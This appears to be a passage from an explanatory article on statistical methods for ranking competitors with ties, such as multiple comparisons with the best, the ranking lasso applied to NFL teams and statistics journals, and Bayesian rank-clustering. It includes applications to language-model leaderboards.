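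Khosravi and Huo also sort the models into tiers by the length of the longest chain of significantly better models above each one, as the longest-chain method does for computer programs. They prove that, with 95 per cent probability, no model's true rank is better than its tier number, so a model in the third tier is third at best. But the first tier also includes every model for which the data are uninformative, and models in different tiers may be tied.

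Tests of the method used past results for 395 language models and tracked the 20 highest-scoring ones through six benchmarks. Halfway through MMLU, the method had established half of the differences in their final scores, enough to separate the models into about three tiers. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it had established almost none. A difference of a single correct answer counts as real because the method predicts scores on the whole benchmark, not on a larger pool of possible questions.

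The method lets an evaluator save money by ending a model's testing once its position is clear enough. Deciding whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU took 6.2 per cent of the full evaluation, because most were far from the top.

### Which models could be best

Someone choosing a model may care only about which models could be first, not which is 14th or 15th. A method called multiple comparisons with the best identifies these possible winners. It drops every model that trails another by more than a threshold and keeps the rest. The analyst chooses the threshold so that the remaining set contains the truly best model at least 95 per cent of the time.

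Asking only which models could be the best allows a lower threshold than testing all pairs, because the only serious error is to drop the best model. In the running example, the threshold is 2.71 points, compared with 3.31 for Tukey's test of all pairs, so A and B are possible winners and C is not. With ten equally precise models and A still in first place, the threshold would be 3.42 points and Tukey's would be 4.47. C, which is 4 points behind A, would still be excluded as a possible winner, although Tukey's test would leave the two tied.

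No two models in the set can differ significantly by this rule, since the worse one would have dropped out. Ties still do not chain beyond the set. B is in and C is out, although they are tied. This is reasonable because a model drops out if any other model is significantly better, and A is significantly better than C.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) draws new samples of prompts, using data modelled on six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, to measure how often the top-ranked model is truly the best. This was the case only 0 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Giving each model's score a 95 per cent confidence interval does not prevent the wrong model from ranking first, because the top-ranked model is often one that the sampled prompts happened to favour.

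Multiple comparisons with the best raised the success rate to at least 95 per cent, but the sets contained between 8 and 35 models. If 35 models were almost level, the best of them would come first in only about 3 per cent of samples, so very low success rates are to be expected. Low rates are also less worrying when models are nearly equal, because a wrong choice performs almost as well as the best model. The set does not show how much worse a wrong choice could be, so a buyer also needs the estimated gaps and their confidence intervals.

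The same approach works for other top places. In the PISA mathematics results, Chetverikov and colleagues found 12 countries that could be among the top five. There is a 95 per cent chance that the list includes all the true top five, but at least seven of the 12 are not in the top five unless some countries are tied.

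## Journals and sports teams: models that estimate some competitors as equal

Most of the methods so far compare competitors in pairs and then have to deal with ties that do not chain. Another approach estimates the strengths of all competitors together and allows some estimates to be exactly equal. Competitors share a rank when their estimates are equal, not when a test finds no difference between them. The result is always a weak order, as with Scott–Knott clustering.

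### The ranking lasso

Masarotto and Varin (2012), in *The ranking lasso and its application to sport tournaments*, proposed such a method for sports leagues. It uses Bradley–Terry scores, like Arena's, with an added advantage for the home team. If i plays at home against j, the probability that i wins is

1/(1 + e^−(h + strength of i − strength of j)).

In the 2010–11 season of the National Football League (NFL), the home advantage h was 0.32, which gives a home team a 58 per cent chance of beating an equal opponent.

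The log-likelihood, ℓ, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual results. The usual estimates are the strengths that make ℓ as large as possible, and they are almost never exactly equal. The ranking lasso instead minimises

−ℓ + λ × Σ wᵢⱼ × |strength of i − strength of j|,

where the sum covers every pair of teams. The first term is small when the strengths fit the results well, and the second is small when the strengths are close together. With λ = 0, the formula gives the usual estimates. As λ rises, teams merge into groups, until all of them have the same strength.

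The penalty can make strengths exactly equal because it uses absolute differences. It pulls two strengths together just as strongly when the gap between them is small as when it is large, so it can close the gap completely. A penalty on squared differences, called a ridge penalty, weakens as the gap shrinks, so it brings strengths closer together without making them equal.

If every pair had the same weight w, the penalty would also shrink large, real differences too much. Masarotto and Varin therefore set each pair's weight to 1 divided by the gap between the two competitors' usual estimates. A pair 0.1 apart has ten times the weight of a pair 1 apart. With equal weights, the method often separated NFL teams from their closest neighbours, and the adaptive weights corrected this.

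The analyst chooses the λ that minimizes −2ℓ plus a fixed amount for each group. That amount is 2 under the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the natural logarithm of the number of games under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), so BIC tends to produce fewer groups. Masarotto and Varin found the choice more reliable when they kept the groups but re-estimated the strengths without the penalty before computing ℓ.

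### Merging three models step by step

The same penalty works on test scores. Suppose models A, B and C score 84, 82.5 and 80 per cent, each with a standard error of 1 point. This is the running example with B half a point higher, and the 5 per cent test still ties B with both A and C but separates A from C. Apart from a constant, −ℓ is now half the sum of the squared differences between the estimates and the observed scores.

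The weights are 1/1.5 = 0.67 for A and B, 1/2.5 = 0.40 for B and C, and 1/4 = 0.25 for A and C. The penalty pulls A down towards B and C by (0.67 + 0.25) × λ, and pulls C up towards A and B by (0.40 + 0.25) × λ. It pulls B up towards A more strongly than down towards C, so B rises by (0.67 − 0.40) × λ. The estimates for A and B become equal when λ reaches 1.27, and all three are equal at 3.33.

| λ | A | B | C | Groups |
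|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 80.0 | A; B; C |
| 1 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 80.7 | A; B; C |
| 1.27 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 80.8 | A and B; C |
| 2 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.3 | A and B; C |
| 3.33 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | A, B and C |

After re-estimation without the penalty, the squared distances add up to 0 for three groups, 1.1 for two and 8.2 for one. AIC adds 2 per group, giving totals of 6, 5.1 and 10.2, so it selects two groups. With 4,800 answers, BIC adds 8.5 per group, giving totals of 25.4, 18.1 and 16.6, so it selects one group containing all three models. AIC therefore separates B and C even though they are statistically tied, while BIC groups A with C even though they differ significantly.

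If B scored exactly 82, the two pulls on it would cancel out, and A and C would reach it at the same time. The method would then produce either three ranks or one.

### Football and hockey teams

The NFL season had 256 games among 32 teams. AIC gives nine groups and BIC gives seven. Both put the New England Patriots alone in the top group and the Atlanta Falcons, Baltimore Ravens and Pittsburgh Steelers together in the second.

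Lower down, AIC puts 16 teams in a single group. Their usual estimates run from −0.16 for the Kansas City Chiefs to −1.03 for the San Francisco 49ers. If those estimates were right, Kansas City would beat San Francisco on a neutral field 70 per cent of the time. Kansas City's estimate is much closer to the Miami Dolphins' 0.19 than to San Francisco's, but Miami is in a better group.

A season also contains too few games to show that any two teams are equal. The usual estimates give Baltimore a 56 per cent chance of beating Atlanta at home, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 9 to 90 per cent. The ranking lasso with AIC gives the two teams the same strength and narrows the interval to 32 to 81 per cent. The interval narrows because the method pulls the estimated strengths of similar teams together, without using more evidence about them.

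Masarotto and Varin also applied the method to 58 American college hockey teams, which played 1,083 games. Nearly three quarters of the possible pairs never met. AIC gives seven groups, the second of which contains 24 teams. Because so many pairs never met, the groups can contradict the usual order. For example, Air Force, with an estimate of −1.27, is in a better group than Michigan Tech, with −1.03.

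The main practical argument for the method is that it predicts better. Masarotto and Varin repeatedly estimated strengths from half of the NFL games and used them to predict the other half. They measured the error as −ℓ for the predicted games, so lower is better. The last row of the table is the error from giving both teams an even chance in all 128 games.

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Usual estimates | 139.9 |
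| Ranking lasso, AIC | 119.1 |
| Ranking lasso, BIC | 117.2 |
| Lasso groups with strengths re-estimated, AIC | 135.2 |
| Lasso groups with strengths re-estimated, BIC | 131.6 |
| Even chances in every game | 88.7 |

The ranking lasso clearly improves on the usual estimates, but most of the improvement disappears when the strengths are restored to their full spread and the teams are kept in their groups. The gain comes mainly from making the strengths less extreme, and only a little from treating some teams as equal. Even the improved predictions are worse than tossing a coin for every game, because half a season is too little data for estimates this extreme.

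### Statistics journals

Varin, Cattelan and Firth (2013), in *Statistical Modelling of Citation Exchange Between Statistics Journals*, applied the ranking lasso to 47 journals. They counted the citations that papers published in 2010 made to papers from 2001 to 2010. Each citation counts as a win for the cited journal over the citing one. They excluded journals' citations to themselves. The resulting strength measures how much more a journal influences the others than they influence it.

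Citations are not independent, and the counts varied 1.76 times as much as independent citations would. Varin and colleagues therefore raised the penalty for each group from 2 to 3.52, which gave ten groups. The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B* is alone in first place and the *Annals of Statistics* alone in second. *Biometrika* and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* share third place. The largest group contains 13 journals.

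The published standard errors make it possible to compare these groups with pairwise tests at the 5 per cent level:

| Journals | Strengths | Gap in standard errors | Pairwise test | Ranking lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Statistics* and *Biometrika* | 1.38 and 1.29 | 0.8 | tie | different groups |
| *Technometrics* and *American Statistician* | 0.53 and 0.40 | 0.6 | tie | different groups |
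| *Journal of Multivariate Analysis* and *Journal of Statistical Computation and Simulation* | −0.45 and −0.92 | 2.8 | significant difference | same group |

*Technometrics* is the lowest journal in its group and the *American Statistician* is the highest in the next, but the data do not distinguish them. The third pair would tie after a correction for all 1,081 comparisons, but the evidence of a difference is still far stronger within that pair than between *Technometrics* and the *American Statistician*.

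Varin and colleagues also checked the strengths against a 2008 government assessment of research in 26 British university departments. For each department, they averaged the strengths of the journals it had published in. The correlation with the official scores was 0.81 without groups and 0.82 with them. They think this supports the idea that small differences between journals are spurious, but a gain of 0.01 across 26 departments is too small to show much.

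### A probability for every grouping

The ranking lasso produces one set of groups but does not measure how certain they are. A Bayesian model can measure this by using the data to update a prior, which is a set of probabilities that describes what is plausible before seeing the data.

*Bayesian Fusion Estimation via t-Shrinkage* (2018) explains why giving every pairwise difference a prior that favours zero works badly. If the competitors form two groups of equal size, about half of the pairwise differences are not zero. A prior under which nearly all of them are zero pulls every estimate towards the overall average.

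In *Bayesian Rank-Clustering*, Pearce and Erosheva (2024) put the prior on the groupings instead. Their model draws a division of the competitors into groups, then one strength for each group. A division into K groups has a prior probability proportional to m^K/K!, where the analyst chooses m. A value near 1 favours few groups, and a value near the number of competitors favours many.

The original running example, with scores of 84, 82 and 80, has five possible groupings. The table shows their probabilities when m = 1 and the prior for each group's true score is a bell curve centred on 82 with a standard deviation of 5 points.

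| Grouping | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 37.5% | 17% |
| A and B equal, C different | 18.75% | 36% |
| B and C equal, A different | 18.75% | 36% |
| A and C equal, B different | 18.75% | 2% |
| All different | 6.25% | 9% |

The rows in which A and B are equal add up to 53 per cent. The total is also 53 per cent for B and C, but only 19 per cent for A and C. Equality is transitive within each row but need not be across these totals, because each total combines a different set of rows. An analyst who treats two models as equal whenever the probability exceeds 50 per cent will again find that A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C differ. Choosing the single most probable grouping would give a weak order, but here two groupings share the highest probability.

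The probability that A and B are equal was 56 per cent before the data, so a figure of 53 per cent afterwards is not evidence that they are equal. The 53 per cent also depends on the prior, and with m = 3 the same scores would give 40 per cent.

In simulations with eight competitors, Pearce and Erosheva's model usually estimated equal competitors as equal, and more reliably with more data. It almost never estimated unequal competitors as equal. However, the better of two competitors from neighbouring groups won 80 per cent of the time, so the simulations do not show how the model handles small differences.

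They also applied the model to the 1,230 games of the 2023–24 NBA basketball season. It gave an 80 per cent probability that the 30 teams formed between six and nine groups. The Boston Celtics, the Oklahoma City Thunder, the Denver Nuggets and the Minnesota Timberwolves appeared to share first place. No team had more than a 4 per cent chance of being in a group of its own. By contrast, in a sample of 1,000 votes from the 2021 Minneapolis mayoral election, the winner, Jacob Frey, was very probably alone in first place.

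*Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to Treatment Ranking in Network Meta-Analysis* (2022) compares antidepressants using a similar prior, which gives two drugs some probability of being exactly equally effective.

### The debate over exact equality

Two football teams or two journals are very unlikely to have exactly the same strength. Pearce and Erosheva describe an election where equality is plausible because two candidates belong to the same party and voters care only about the party. But they also group competitors when there is too little data to separate them, so a shared rank can mean either that the competitors are equal or that we can't tell which is better.

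*Statistical modelling of citation exchange between statistics journals* (2016), the final version of the journal study, includes a comment by the statistician John Aston, who warns that the lasso can create "the illusion of true equality" between journals when there is not enough information to separate them. Lenth made a similar objection to letter displays. A caption can correct the impression of equality in a letter display, but in this model a shared rank does mean that the journals are estimated to be equal.

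The groups also depend on the method. Jason Wyse and Arthur White fitted a different model to the same citations, with the number of groups set at seven. Their model groups the *Annals of Statistics* with the two journals below it, and *Technometrics* with the *American Statistician*. Karin Dorman and Ranjan Maitra used another model and tested every pair. They found that Series A of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* ties with both *Biometrika* and *Biometrics*, but that *Biometrika* is significantly better than *Biometrics*. A method that gives each journal one rank cannot show this pattern.

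Defenders of grouping can reply that the groups are a summary and need not be literally true. Varin and colleagues recommend them mainly for prediction, where ignoring small differences is likely to help. For presenting results, they say separate estimates with realistically wide intervals will often be enough. The prediction argument is a better reason to shrink the estimates than to make them equal, as the football results show. *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) lists several kinds of shrinkage that can improve on the usual estimates when there are many competitors, including a lasso that forms groups.

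Groups can still be useful when someone has to act on a ranking. Pearce and Erosheva imagine an agency that can fund two grants and finds two proposals tied for second place. They suggest a lottery between the two, which is fairer than choosing the more famous applicant. But the data may not separate those two from the proposal just below them either, and that proposal would have no chance in the lottery. So the agency should check how the tied proposals compare with those just below them before it decides which can enter.

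Evaluators of AI models seem to have rarely used either method. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, fits Bradley–Terry scores without a penalty. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) adds a small ridge penalty, which pulls the scores slightly closer together but still gives each model its own score.
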